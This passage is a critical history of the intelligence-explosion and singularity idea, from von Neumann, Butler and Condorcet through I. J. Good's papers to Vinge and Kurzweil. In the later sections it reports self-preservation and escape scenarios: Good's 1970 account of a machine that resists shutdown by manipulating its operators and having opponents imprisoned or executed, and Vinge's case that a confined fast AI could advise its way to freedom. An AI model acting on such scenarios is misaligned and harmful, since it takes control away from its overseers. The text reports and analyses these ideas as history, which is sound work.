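- a constructor, which reads an instruction and builds whatever machine the instruction describes;
- a copier, which duplicates the instruction;
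- a controller, which runs the constructor and then the copier, puts the duplicate instruction inside the new machine and releases it.

If the instruction given to this assembly describes the assembly itself, the constructor builds a second assembly and the copier gives it a copy of the instruction, so the new machine can repeat the process. The instruction needs to describe only the machinery, because the copier can duplicate the instruction without interpreting it. If the instruction also had to describe itself, that description would have to contain another description, and so on without end.

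Von Neumann noticed that the instruction works roughly like a gene. An accidental change in it would usually be fatal, but occasionally the altered machine could still reproduce and would pass the change on.

Von Neumann concluded that machines below a certain level of complication can build only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can reproduce themselves or even build "higher entities". In a lecture at the University of Illinois in December 1949, he called this level a "critical size". Above it, he said, the building of machines by machines, "if properly arranged, can become explosive", with each machine producing others more complex and capable than itself.

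Von Neumann guessed that the threshold was in the millions of parts, if the parts were simple and came in one or two dozen kinds, but he had no good estimate. He also warned that everything he had said would remain vague until someone defined complication correctly. He pointed out that physicists had to study simple mechanical and thermal systems for a long time before they arrived at the right concepts of energy and entropy.

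Von Neumann's argument is so similar to Good's that lukeprog thinks von Neumann came very close to stating the idea of an intelligence explosion. In both arguments, each machine can build one better than itself once a threshold has been passed. Von Neumann used "complication" to mean how difficult and involved a machine's purposeful operations could be, which is close to what people mean by intelligence, though he was willing to use the number of parts as a crude measure.

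But von Neumann's machine has no means of devising a better design. The constructor can build something more complex than itself only if it receives a longer instruction, which von Neumann identified as the source of the extra complexity. A better instruction has to come from outside or from useful accidental changes. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, supports the second possibility. It describes von Neumann's aim as machines that would do useful work as well as reproduce, and whose tasks could become more complex as the machines evolved.

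Von Neumann's threshold is far lower than Good's. Bacteria can reproduce, and their distant relatives evolved into much more complex organisms, so life passed von Neumann's threshold more than three billion years ago. Evolution then took most of the time since to produce a species that could build a computer. Growth that is "explosive" in his sense can therefore be extremely slow. Good expected improvements to come quickly because his machine must already be better than people at design, and can search for them deliberately instead of relying on chance.

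Good probably did not get the word "explosion" from the Illinois lecture. The lecture appeared in von Neumann's posthumous book, which Arthur Burks edited and published in 1966, the year after Good's famous paper.

### The "essential singularity"

Von Neumann also has a place in this history because of a conversation about an "essential singularity", which Ulam recalled in his 1958 obituary of von Neumann. Ulam mentioned technical progress and "changes in the mode of human life", but not thinking machines or machines that build other machines.

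The passage is weak evidence of what von Neumann thought. It is a single sentence about an undated conversation, published after his death, and it is unclear which of the two friends chose the word "singularity". Both would have known "essential singularity" as a technical term for a point near which a function behaves wildly. In any region around such a point, however small, the function comes as close as one likes to every possible value. This would be a good image for a future that nobody can predict, but Ulam gave no sign that he meant it so exactly.

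Von Neumann's published writing on the subject fits the broader reading. In *Can We Survive Technology?*, a 1955 essay, he worried about nuclear weapons, control of the climate and the difficulty of fitting ever more powerful technology onto a planet of fixed size. There is no evidence that he himself connected the "explosive" machines of 1949 with the "singularity" of the obituary, so the evidence does not support crediting him with the whole modern idea.

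### Condorcet, Butler and Campbell

In a 2019 article, the political scientist Mahendra Prasad argued that the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, was the first to propose an intelligence explosion. Condorcet's *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind*, published in 1795 after his death, predicts that knowledge, education, scientific instruments and even people's natural faculties will continue to improve without any fixed limit. This describes a feedback loop, since better-educated people with better instruments discover more, and their discoveries improve education and instruments in turn.

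Prasad's case depends on defining an intelligence explosion broadly, as any accelerating growth of knowledge or technology that radically changes humanity. Condorcet's account fits that definition well, but in it people do the learning and inventing, and no machine takes over the work. Condorcet is better described as an early believer in accelerating change than as the first person to make Good's argument.

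Samuel Butler published *Darwin among the Machines* in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863, warning that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". In the passages that lukeprog quotes, Butler expects people to become "the inferior race" and demands the destruction of every machine. The fear of being surpassed and ruled by machines is therefore much older than the computer, and Turing acknowledged Butler as his source for it.

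In Butler's article, however, people make the machines more powerful. In *Erewhon* he added that machines have a kind of reproductive system, since they make other machines. He argued that they can have one even though they need human help, because red clover needs bees to reproduce and nobody concludes that it has no reproductive system. This is closer to von Neumann's subject than to Good's, because Butler's machines evolve faster than animals but cannot design better machines.

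In 1932 the American science-fiction writer John W. Campbell published *The Last Evolution*, a story in which thinking machines design successors more capable than anything people have built, during an alien invasion that humanity does not survive. Campbell has a better claim than Condorcet or Butler to have imagined machines improving on machines before Good did. As he was writing fiction, he did not have to show that real machines would do the same.

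## I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, 1959 to 1970

Good connected two ideas that Turing and von Neumann had left separate by arguing that a machine that surpasses people would also design the next machine. He first made this argument in a lecture at IBM's research centre in Yorktown Heights, New York, on 17 December 1958, and returned to it several times over the next twelve years. Most of his doubts about it appear outside the famous paragraph of 1965.

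Good traced the idea back to a book review. In *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books*, Good (1951) discussed Douglas Hartree's lectures on calculating machines. Hartree had an open mind about whether machines would ever "think for themselves". Good replied that if future machines could, machines designed before 1948 presumably could too, given a suitable program and some random numbers in memory. He wrote that a nearly human, or perhaps superhuman, machine "could become a modern oracle". He thought a machine would probably overtake human intelligence once it could do its own programming.

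In the review, Good described a threshold, a machine able to program itself, but did not claim that such a machine would go on to program something better. He still cited this page in 1962 and again in 1965 as an early source for the intelligence explosion.

### The IBM lecture

The lecture was about the perceptron, an early artificial neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had invented to learn to recognise shapes. Such a network is a set of simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, that pass signals to one another through connections of adjustable strength. Good, who then worked for the Royal Naval Scientific Service, was not very impressed. Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems, and Good knew of no proper report of the experiments, only "a rumour" that the machine could tell squares from circles. He credited Rosenblatt first with choosing a good name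 and getting a lot of publicity for it, but he supported the research.

Good's *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959) makes its larger argument on the last page. Once people had a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they could use it to design a better one. "At this point an 'explosion' will clearly occur," he wrote. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. The result might be utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He thought the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

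Good also thought that a mechanical brain would probably not be really useful until it was near a "critical size". If so, people would go very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones. He wanted more work on imitating intelligence with ordinary computers, to lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. He offered no evidence for the critical size, and he soon weakened the idea. In 1962 he wrote that machines with only "a modicum of intelligence" and an immense memory would almost certainly transform scientific research and trading.

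Earlier in the lecture, Good had described something closer to strong recursive self-improvement. He said that an organisation with an aim learns if it changes its procedure in the light of experience in a way that tends to improve it. The method it uses to make these changes is also a procedure, which he called type II, and it can improve with experience too, "and so on". He conjectured that successive layers of the cortex, the outer part of the brain, correspond to higher and higher types of learning. He did not mention these types in the passage on the explosion, and they would not produce one by themselves. If his conjecture is right, every human brain already learns at several of these levels without causing an intelligence explosion.

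Good thought it "odds on" that someone would develop a really useful artificial brain within a hundred years. If so, he guessed that it would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which is about thirteen to thirty years, or roughly 1972 to 1988. The main argument against this was the huge number of neurons in the human cortex. But he expected electronic parts to be perhaps a million times as fast as neurons within ten years, and he pointed out that engineers can select intelligently, while evolution is wasteful and blind.

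The perceptron seems to have mattered to Good more than his scepticism suggests. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, reports a 1996 interview in which Good said that reading about neural networks had led him to write the 1965 paper. He had thought neural networks as likely as programming to lead to an intelligent machine. This explains why he wrote the paper better than it explains where the idea came from, since the 1951 threshold was about programming and came before the perceptron.

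### The baby Newton and the selfish machine

Good's 1962 essay *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* described a route to the first machine. It appeared in *The Scientist Speculates*, an anthology of "partly baked ideas" that he edited with two colleagues. Good noted that evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years were in human form. He inferred that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would then cost many times as much, but one that matched the baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than that. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was constructed, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

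How long evolution took over each step is a poor guide to how hard that step would be for an engineer. Evolution was not aiming at intelligence, and a change that took it a million years might still be very difficult to copy. By 1965 Good had moved the hard part from the level of the lizard to that of the ape. He thought a baby's ability to become familiar with the world around it was more remarkable than anything it learnt later. In both versions he took the distance from an ordinary person to a genius to be short, so he expected machines to cross it quickly.

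In his 1962 essay, Good used "explosive" to describe the development of science. He explained in a note that he meant far faster than any science had ever developed. Medicine, for example, would make giant strides every month. This claim is weaker than the one he made in 1965, because many machines could speed up science in this way without ever becoming more intelligent, if they were good enough at research.

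Good then raised a difficulty that few people had considered. A selfish machine might not want to design a much better one, because the better one would replace it. His answer was to let the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. He came back to the point in 1965, when he recalled a science-fiction story about a machine that refused to design its successor because it did not want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could acquire new equipment and gradually improve itself "out of all recognition". (Turing had used the same phrase in 1947 about a program that rewrites itself, but it is a common one.)

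This answer works if the machine only fears being replaced, but not if it cares about its present aims, because it may no longer have them once it has changed beyond recognition. Good's solution also makes the machine harder for people to supervise. With separate generations, they could at least examine each new design before switching it on.

The essay also bears on Turing's remark that the whole human community searches for new techniques. Good expected his machines to communicate so closely that they could act as one, whereas human committees have to rely on speech. If the connection were tight enough, he thought, it would be "a matter of definition" whether there was one machine or several. The network as a whole, rather than any single machine, would then have to match the community of engineers.

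Good wanted the world to end up with only one such oracle, controlled by the United Nations, because separate machines might come into conflict. He supposed that if America and Russia built the first two, the machines would meet at a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and decide to join together. "Oracles of the world unite!" he added. In Dennis Feltham Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the American and Soviet computers link up and force both governments to submit.

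Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978, but he allowed that it might never happen. If there were a ceiling to the intelligence of machines, they would translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, but most of the work would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted people. The main hope of an explosion would then lie in specially bred men and women. He thought it "odds on" that no ceiling existed. In another note he wondered whether a brain above a certain size would have problems of organisation that could not be overcome, as businesses and countries can. This might explain why people are not more intelligent, though he preferred other explanations, such as that a larger head would make them top-heavy.

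An editor's note at the end of the essay raised a separate objection. Some problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make progress on them. The note's example, psychical research, now seems a poor choice, but the objection does not depend on it. A more intelligent machine will not produce explosive progress if the remaining problems are much harder than those already solved.

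### The paper of 1965

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* appeared in the sixth volume of *Advances in Computers*. Good had given talks on the subject in October 1962 and January 1963, and he finished the first draft that April. The famous paragraph is on the third page. Most of the other fifty or so pages are about memory, meaning and the brain.

Good's paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good gave no direct argument for this claim. A little later he wrote that such machines might solve problems "created by microbes and men" and would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely. Barrat suggests that Good was thinking of the nuclear arms race, pollution and war. The list is Barrat's, but it is a reasonable guess, since Good later connected the opening sentence with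 the Cold War. Even if such a machine could help people survive, it would not follow that they would die out without it.

In the famous paragraph, Good defined the ultraintelligent machine in a way that already made it a better designer than any person. He inferred from this that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. That inference rests on several assumptions, including that a machine better at design than any one person is also better than the large team that built it.

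Good used the argument to answer B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, because it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that people could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. He took Bowden's remark as proof that highly intelligent people could overlook the explosion. Good was guessing at the factor of two, and he was again assuming that ordinary and superhuman intelligence are close together.

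The paragraph concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that many people leave out when they quote it. In 1958 Good had expected people to give the machines the right aims, but now he expected a machine to explain how to control it. People could rely on that explanation only if the machine was already docile and honest, and if it was neither, they might be unable to find the mistake. The condition makes more sense if the advice is about later machines, which a docile first machine would design. Good did not discuss any of this. In a passage from 1982 that lukeprog quotes, he considered a similar plan for ethics, in which people would first build an ultraintelligent machine and then ask it to solve the philosophical problems involved in making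 machines ethical.

Good found it curious that people so rarely made his point outside science fiction, and added that it was "sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously". He knew his remarks might seem fanciful, but to him they were "very real and urgent". He also asked whether a machine could feel pain, especially if it contained chemical neurons, and whether it would be right to dismantle an ultraintelligent machine when it became obsolete.

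He then estimated the machine's value. The economist C. F. Carter had put the value to the world of John Maynard Keynes at £100,000 million or more. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes", or £100,000 million million. Although the unit was a joke, he meant the comparison seriously. He also warned that "the sign is uncertain", because the human race might become redundant. This warning matters more than the figure, because if nobody knows whether the value is positive or negative, its size is as good a reason to fear the machine as to build it.

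The cost was easier to estimate. Good thought people might be able to simulate every neuron in a brain for about a hundred billion dollars, or ten dollars per neuron. He doubted that anyone would provide more than a "millikeynes", or £100 million, and thought even that might be hard to raise without building the machine first. At the exchange rate of the time, £100 million was less than a three-hundredth of the simulation's cost. He hoped that by about 1980 the achievements of people working very closely with computers would encourage larger grants.

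Good concluded that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century and that it would lead to an intelligence explosion. This was more cautious than his guess of 1978 as the date, but nobody had built such a machine by the end of the century.

### Neurons, radio and the digits of pi

Good believed the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain a very large artificial neural network that worked closely with an ordinary computer and a large store of information. His main reason was that the brain does so much at once. He expected computers to send pulses about a million times as fast as neurons, but the human cortex has some five billion neurons, each with thousands of connections. The machine would therefore probably have to be "ultraparallel", with millions of units working at the same time. Wiring so many units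 together would be difficult, so he suggested giving many of them a tiny radio transmitter and receiver. Two units would be connected if they used nearly the same frequency, and the machine would strengthen the connection by tuning their frequencies closer together.

He adapted a theory that the psychologist Donald Hebb had published in 1949 to explain how the network would think. Hebb proposed that a thought corresponds to a "cell assembly", a large group of neurons that keep one another active for a short time, which Good took to be about half a second. An assembly might represent a word or a familiar phrase. Each neuron belongs to many assemblies, so losing a few neurons does not destroy any particular memory.

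Good estimated the size of an assembly by comparing the brain to a punched card. Suppose that each of twenty facts about a document punches a random fraction p of the positions on its card. The share of positions left unpunched is then (1 − p)²⁰. The greatest variety of cards is possible when half the positions are punched, so p should satisfy

(1 − p)²⁰ = ½

This gives p = 0.034, so a word might occupy about a thirtieth of the neurons in the cortex. He took the number twenty from the game of Twenty Questions and admitted that the result was "not much better than a guess".

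Good added the idea of the subassembly. When an assembly tires and breaks up, smaller and more tightly connected groups within it stay active, typically for about ten seconds. The next thought depends on current sensory input, the assembly that is now active, and the subassemblies still active from earlier assemblies. Two ideas are associated if their assemblies share subassemblies.

He illustrated this with people who can recite hundreds of digits of pi, such as the mathematician A. C. Aitken. If the brain has one assembly for each digit from 0 to 9, the last digit alone cannot determine the next, because the same digit is followed by different digits in different places. But if no run of six digits occurs twice in the first 500, the last six are enough. For example, the digit after 415926 is 5. Because the subassemblies of each digit die away at different times, those still active would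 record the last few digits and their order.

Good also proposed a measure of meaning. For a given state of mind, he compared how probable a particular next thought would be if the person had been told that a statement was true and if the person had been told that it was false. The meaning of the statement is the whole set of these comparisons:

log (probability of the next thought after hearing the statement ÷ its probability after hearing the denial)

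He and Turing had used this kind of score to weigh evidence during the war, but for letters rather than thoughts. He argued that brains store meanings because doing so takes fewer links. If people can express each of two ideas in a hundred ways, a brain would need 10,000 links to connect every sentence for one idea to every sentence for the other, but only one link to connect their meanings.

The network would learn through small random changes. A connection that had just helped a unit to fire would have some chance of strengthening by one step, and an idle one would have some chance of weakening by one step. The weakening would make memories fade and keep the connections from all reaching full strength. A human instructor would teach the machine by reward and punishment, much as people teach a child, and artificial limbs and senses would make the lessons easier. Good thought the machine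 might also benefit from periods of rest, though "not by being switched off".

Some of Good's ideas closely resemble later practice. Engineers now build large neural networks, run them on highly parallel chips, and train them by changing the strengths of connections. They often connect these networks to ordinary programs and searchable stores of documents, as Good suggested. He saw that a machine could relate "ferry" to "fare" even if the two words had never appeared together in its input, because "ferry" and "bus" appear near similar words. Language models learn much about words in this way. Good also thought that "money and complication" could make up for lack of ingenuity. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he supposed that a careless design with ten trillion components might do as well as a good one with a billion. Developers later found that making networks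 larger could greatly improve them.

Other parts of Good's proposal look different from modern systems. Nobody builds large networks out of radio sets, and the leading networks do not have half-second assemblies or a central control region copied from the brain. Developers mostly train them by calculating how a small change to each connection would affect the network's errors, which is much more exact than strengthening and weakening connections at random. Language models learn first from enormous quantities of text, and only afterwards from anything like an instructor's rewards. Good also got the order of difficulty wrong, at least for these machines, which wrote fluent prose before any robot could match an ape at moving around and handling things.

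Good never mentions how the machine works in his argument for the explosion, so his success in predicting neural networks is not evidence for it. He thought the subassembly theory would still be useful to psychology if the first machine turned out to have no neural network. The design does matter to his proviso about docility. In 1958 he had recommended some randomness because it could solve problems of design "by simply evading them", and he had noted that people might copy the structure of a brain without understanding it. People who built a machine this way might not know its goals. He also expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, on principles he did not try to guess.

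### Why switching off the power may fail

In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) divided computers into thirteen generations, the last five of which had not yet arrived, and expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades. He also mentioned a proposal for "press-button peace", in which computers would help countries cooperate. But he had become more interested in precautions. He argued that even if such a machine was unlikely to arrive soon, its consequences, good or bad, would be so enormous that people should start to consider them. He called for an association to do so, and hoped that the safeguards would have been thoroughly discussed by 1980.

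lukeprog quotes his answer to people who thought they could simply switch the machine off, as Turing had suggested in his broadcast of 1951. Good described how a machine could make this impossible. It could recommend its own operators and advise their employers to pay them well, choosing older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Then it could replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. He concluded that people must watch the "motivation" of the machines, as they should with politicians.

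In the early steps, the machine gives advice and people take it because it is usually good, which requires no force and hardly any technology. In the 1962 essay Good had looked forward to machines that made useful political and economic suggestions, and joked that they should come in "impressive status-acquiring boxes". By 1970 he saw that the same trust could give a machine power. The story assumes that the machine would try to stay switched on, but the quoted passage does not explain why. A machine with almost any long-term aim would have a reason to, since it could not pursue the aim once it was off.

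Good also considered a world in which machines had taken over and people had died out. He wrote that if machines cannot be conscious, this would be "a zombie world", complex but pointless, with nobody to take an interest in it. He gave such a world a value of zero, and thought it preferable to the many human societies in which most people had lived in misery while a few lived in luxury, since he gave those a negative value. That comparison does not make extinction acceptable, because people who died out would also lose any chance of a society with a positive value, and Good had claimed in 1965 that the machines might help people to survive indefinitely.

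### From survival to extinction

Good moved to Virginia Tech in 1967 and spent the rest of his career there. After Good died in 2009, Barrat visited Good's friends and learned from Leslie Pendleton, Good's former assistant, that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. She gave Barrat a short autobiography that Good had written in the third person when he received the IEEE Computer Society's Computer Pioneer Award in 1998. Good had submitted the text, but nobody read it out at the ceremony.

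In it, Good recalled that he had written the opening sentence of the 1965 paper "during the Cold War", and said he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

Barrat is the only source for this text, and he is not always accurate. He puts Good in Hut 18 at Bletchley Park instead of Hut 8, and dates Good's work on the perceptron for IBM to 1960, more than a year after the lecture. But he had a copy of the biography when he quoted it, and he names the person who supplied it, so there is little reason to doubt the wording.

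The wording shows a narrower change than Pendleton remembered. Good did not withdraw the argument for an intelligence explosion, and his fear of the machines depends on their becoming very powerful. He had already named extermination as a possible outcome in 1958, said in 1965 that it was uncertain whether the machine's value would be positive or negative, and asked for safeguards in 1970. Barrat had counted him among the optimists mainly because of the one sentence that Good now wanted to correct. Good's view of competition between countries had changed most. In 1962 he had supposed that the American and Russian machines would agree to join together, but by 1998 he thought that rivalry between countries would stop people from keeping control of the machines.

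## How Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil made the singularity a public idea

Good published his argument in a yearbook for computer specialists. Vinge brought a related idea to magazine readers and science-fiction fans in the 1980s, and Kurzweil wrote a bestselling book about it in 2005. Over time the idea came to include promises that Good had never made, including personal immortality and the merging of people with machines, and these attracted much of the later mockery. By 2026 the heads of several AI companies were saying that the singularity was near or had already begun.

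### The story nobody could write

In 1966 John W. Campbell, who had written *The Last Evolution*, published Vinge's story "Bookworm, Run!" in *Analog*, the magazine he edited. Its hero is a chimpanzee whose brain is linked directly to a computer's store of knowledge. Vinge later recalled that when he proposed a sequel about a human with the same link, Campbell told him that no one, including Vinge, could write it.

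Novelists can make a character seem quicker than any real person by spending a week on a reply that the character gives at once, or by deciding who committed a murder before the detective sees the clues. This works for what Vinge later called weak superhumanity, a mind like ours but faster. It doesn't work for a mind that is qualitatively better, because writers can't give a character an idea they can't have themselves.

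In January 1983 Vinge turned this professional difficulty into a claim about the real future, in a column for *Omni*, a magazine of science and science fiction. Once people had created intelligences greater than their own, he wrote, "the world will pass far beyond our understanding". Good had already named extermination as a possible outcome in 1958, although the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, traces today's warnings of human extinction by AI to Vinge's column. Vinge contributed the idea of a limit on human foresight and a memorable word for it, "singularity".

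The novelist's difficulty only partly applies to forecasting. A forecaster may be able to predict the result even if they can't follow the thinking behind it, as with Deep Blue's chess.

Vinge found ways around the problem in his novels. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), the characters spend the critical period inside force fields that stop time, and come out to find almost everyone else gone. They never learn for certain what happened. In an afterword, Vinge wrote that a clean disappearance of the human race seemed very unlikely. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), which shared the Hugo Award for best novel, superhuman minds can exist only in the outer parts of the galaxy, so characters of ordinary intelligence can still live elsewhere.

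### Four routes to a superhuman mind

Vinge made the full argument in his 1993 essay, which he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium that March. The *Whole Earth Review* printed a slightly different version that winter, and the essay spread widely online. Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and added: "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." He saw four ways in which it might happen:

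- a computer might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- a large computer network might wake up, together with its users, as a single superhuman entity;
- the connection between people and computers might become so close that the users themselves would count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

Vinge took the number of routes as a further reason for confidence. If each had, say, a 30 per cent chance of succeeding by 2030, and the four were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 76 per cent. But Vinge also wrote that the first three depended largely on better hardware. If those three succeeded or failed together, the chance would fall to 51 per cent.

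Good had touched on close partnerships between people and computers, but Vinge treated them as a separate route to superhuman intelligence, which he called intelligence amplification. He thought it was probably much easier than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building the human half. He guessed that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could already get full marks on any written intelligence test.

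Among other projects, Vinge proposed letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. Garry Kasparov played a match of this kind in 1998, and for some years good teams could beat the best programs playing alone. Later programs were so strong that a human partner added little, so in chess, at least, amplifying human intelligence was a stage on the way to machines that did better without people.

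Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification would be clearly safer than AI, but he came to doubt it. If only some people improved their minds, they might form "a rather sinister elite". They would also keep the competitive instincts that humans evolved over millions of years, so a machine designed from scratch might be kinder.

### What Vinge took from Good and von Neumann

Vinge quoted Good's famous paragraph, including the condition about docility, and von Neumann's remark about an "essential singularity" as Ulam had reported it. He also explained why he expected progress to speed up. Animals mostly adapt only as fast as natural selection allows, by trying things out in the world, but people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by simulating possibilities in their heads. He thought machines that ran such simulations even faster would be as far from us as we are from other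 animals.

This argument relies on speed, but imagining an experiment is quick only if whoever imagines it knows enough to predict the result. Otherwise someone has to build the device or grow the cells, and a faster mind has to wait just as long as a slower one.

Vinge thought Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its "most disturbing consequences". He wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. The criticism fits the paragraph Vinge quoted, but is unfair to Good, who gave warnings in 1970. Vinge also credited Good with a "Meta-Golden Rule", roughly that you should treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you, though he admitted he could not find where Good had written it.

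Vinge also described what the world would look like if he was wrong. At a workshop in August 1992, some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, while others suspected the gap might be as large as a factor of ten billion. If the higher figure was right, Vinge expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s because people couldn't automate the design work. Some machines would be very powerful, but nothing would ever "wake up". He thought people would probably look back on the period as both a golden age and the end of progress.

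### Why Vinge thought confinement would fail

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, agreed with Vinge that superhuman machines were coming and that they were dangerous. But he thought people could confine them, examine their results and use those results safely. Vinge disagreed. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly and allowed them only limited information from outside. A year for the prisoner would feel like about half a minute to the masters. Vinge had little doubt that, within a few years of their own time, prisoners could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

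The thought experiment depends on the prisoner wanting to leave and the masters acting on the advice. Thinking faster also gives the prisoner more time but no new facts. A prisoner who has exchanged three messages with the masters can think about those messages for a thousand years without learning what is behind the door. The masters could also be more careful, for instance by asking only for mathematical proofs and checking each one with a simple program.

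Vinge's other argument answers part of this. He considered building rules into the machine's mind, like the laws that keep Isaac Asimov's fictional robots from harming people. He thought any rules strict enough to work would also make the machine less capable than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the more dangerous design. The same applies to a machine allowed to produce only proofs. It might be safe, but companies and armies would want one that could do more. The case against confinement therefore depends less on whether a clever machine could escape than on whether all the competitors would accept less capable machines for the sake of safety.

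Vinge was sure that laws could not stop advances in automation. He argued that each advance brings such large economic, military and even artistic advantages that banning it would only ensure that somebody else got there first. He presented this as a general truth about competition and did not discuss cases in which countries had agreed to limit a technology.

### Living forever

Good had hoped that ultraintelligent machines would help the human race survive indefinitely. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, a version of the same essay that circulates online, Vinge (1993) also considered immortality for individuals. He thought it would be achievable in the best outcome, at least for as long as the universe could be made to last. But it troubled him, because a mind that never grew would become like "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years, and one that did grow might eventually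 have no fellow feeling for the person it had once been.

He also expected that minds after the singularity could copy and merge parts of themselves, which would undermine the ordinary idea of a self. The essay often uses religious language. Vinge imagined a universe of "benevolent gods" and wrote that he might wish to become one. But he was much less sure than his successors that anyone should look forward to the singularity.

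### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil invented a reading machine for blind people and a well-known electronic keyboard before he wrote about the future of AI in *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) and *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He took up Vinge's word in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), a book of more than 600 pages subtitled *When Humans Transcend Biology*.

The book's main argument is what Kurzweil calls the law of accelerating returns. It starts from a feedback loop in which engineers use each generation of technology to make the next, as when they design new chips on existing computers. Kurzweil accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then leveling off as it approaches its limits. But he argues that as one method runs out, the pressure to find another grows, and the new method starts a new S-curve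 where the old one ended. Over the long run, the series of curves looks like one smooth exponential. Success also attracts investment, so he expects the rate of growth itself to rise.

Computing is his best example. He counts five methods so far: electromechanical devices, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected progress in integrated circuits to slow by about 2020, and thought carbon nanotubes were their most likely successor.

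The succession of five methods is evidence that computing has outlived its individual technologies. But pressure to find a replacement does not guarantee that one exists. Airlines would have liked faster aircraft, yet most passengers fly no faster today than in the 1960s. Kurzweil generalised his law from technologies that kept improving, and it cannot be used to predict which ones will.

Kurzweil estimated that 10^16 calculations per second and 10^13 bits of memory could match a human brain, and that $1,000 would buy this much computing power by around 2020. He thought researchers would also have to learn how the brain produces intelligence, by scanning it in ever finer detail, and he predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test in 2029. The neuroscientist David Linden objected that Kurzweil confused collecting biological data with understanding it. For example, sequencing a genome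 has become enormously cheaper, while knowledge of what genes do has grown far more slowly.

Kurzweil also took his famous date of 2045 from the hardware curve. He expected that by then $1,000 would buy about as much computation as all living human brains perform together. If people spent a trillion dollars a year on computers, a billion times that amount, the machines made in a single year would have a billion times the computing power of the whole human race. He chose 2045 because he thought a change of that size would surely transform human life. His calculation doesn't include machines designing better machines, so even if every number in it were right, it would be of little use for predicting when Good's explosion might start.

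### Merging with machines

Kurzweil's book predicts that people will merge with machines rather than be left behind by them, as in Good's argument. He expects tiny robots in the bloodstream to connect brains directly to computers, so that more and more of each person's thinking takes place outside the biological brain. In his view, the resulting intelligence would still belong to human civilisation, and he calls even future machines "human-like".

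This is also part of his answer to the problem of control. He argues that machine intelligence will reflect human values because it will develop within human society, so the best protection is to strengthen liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge. But people do not always adopt their society's best values, and Kurzweil gives little reason to expect machines to be more reliable. Vinge's worry about an enhanced elite also applies, because people who refused the implants or could not afford them would be in much the same position as everyone is in Good's version.

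Kurzweil also hopes to defeat death. In his account, genetic medicine would first slow ageing and cure the major diseases, and small robots would then repair the body from inside. He reported taking 250 supplement pills a day in order to live long enough to benefit.

The final step is mind uploading. Kurzweil thinks it would take about a thousand times as much computing power as a general model of the brain, and a hundred thousand times as much memory, because the computer would have to reproduce the details that make someone a particular person. He expected the technology to be available by about 2040.

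Kurzweil holds that a person is a pattern rather than a particular set of molecules, and the body does replace most of its molecules over time. Suppose a machine scanned a woman's brain without harming it and started a perfect copy. The copy would remember her childhood and insist that it was her, and Kurzweil's view explains why it has a claim to be. But the original woman would still be there, and she would still die, so the view offers her little comfort. Kurzweil expected most people to change gradually instead, as implants took over one function after another, which would leave no original behind. Philosophers still dispute whether gradual replacement would preserve the person or only make the loss harder to notice.

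Kurzweil ends the book by predicting that, after the singularity, intelligence will spread through the universe and use its matter and energy. He writes that evolution moves towards greater knowledge, beauty, creativity and love, qualities that people believe God has without limit. He calls the escape from biology a spiritual undertaking.

Good never promised his readers that they would live forever, move into a computer or help to wake the universe. These promises don't follow from his claim that machines could design better machines, so someone who found them all absurd would still have to answer his argument. But journalists often reported them as the main point. When *Time* put the singularity on its cover in February 2011, the headline was "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal".

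### Extropians, Singularitarians and summits

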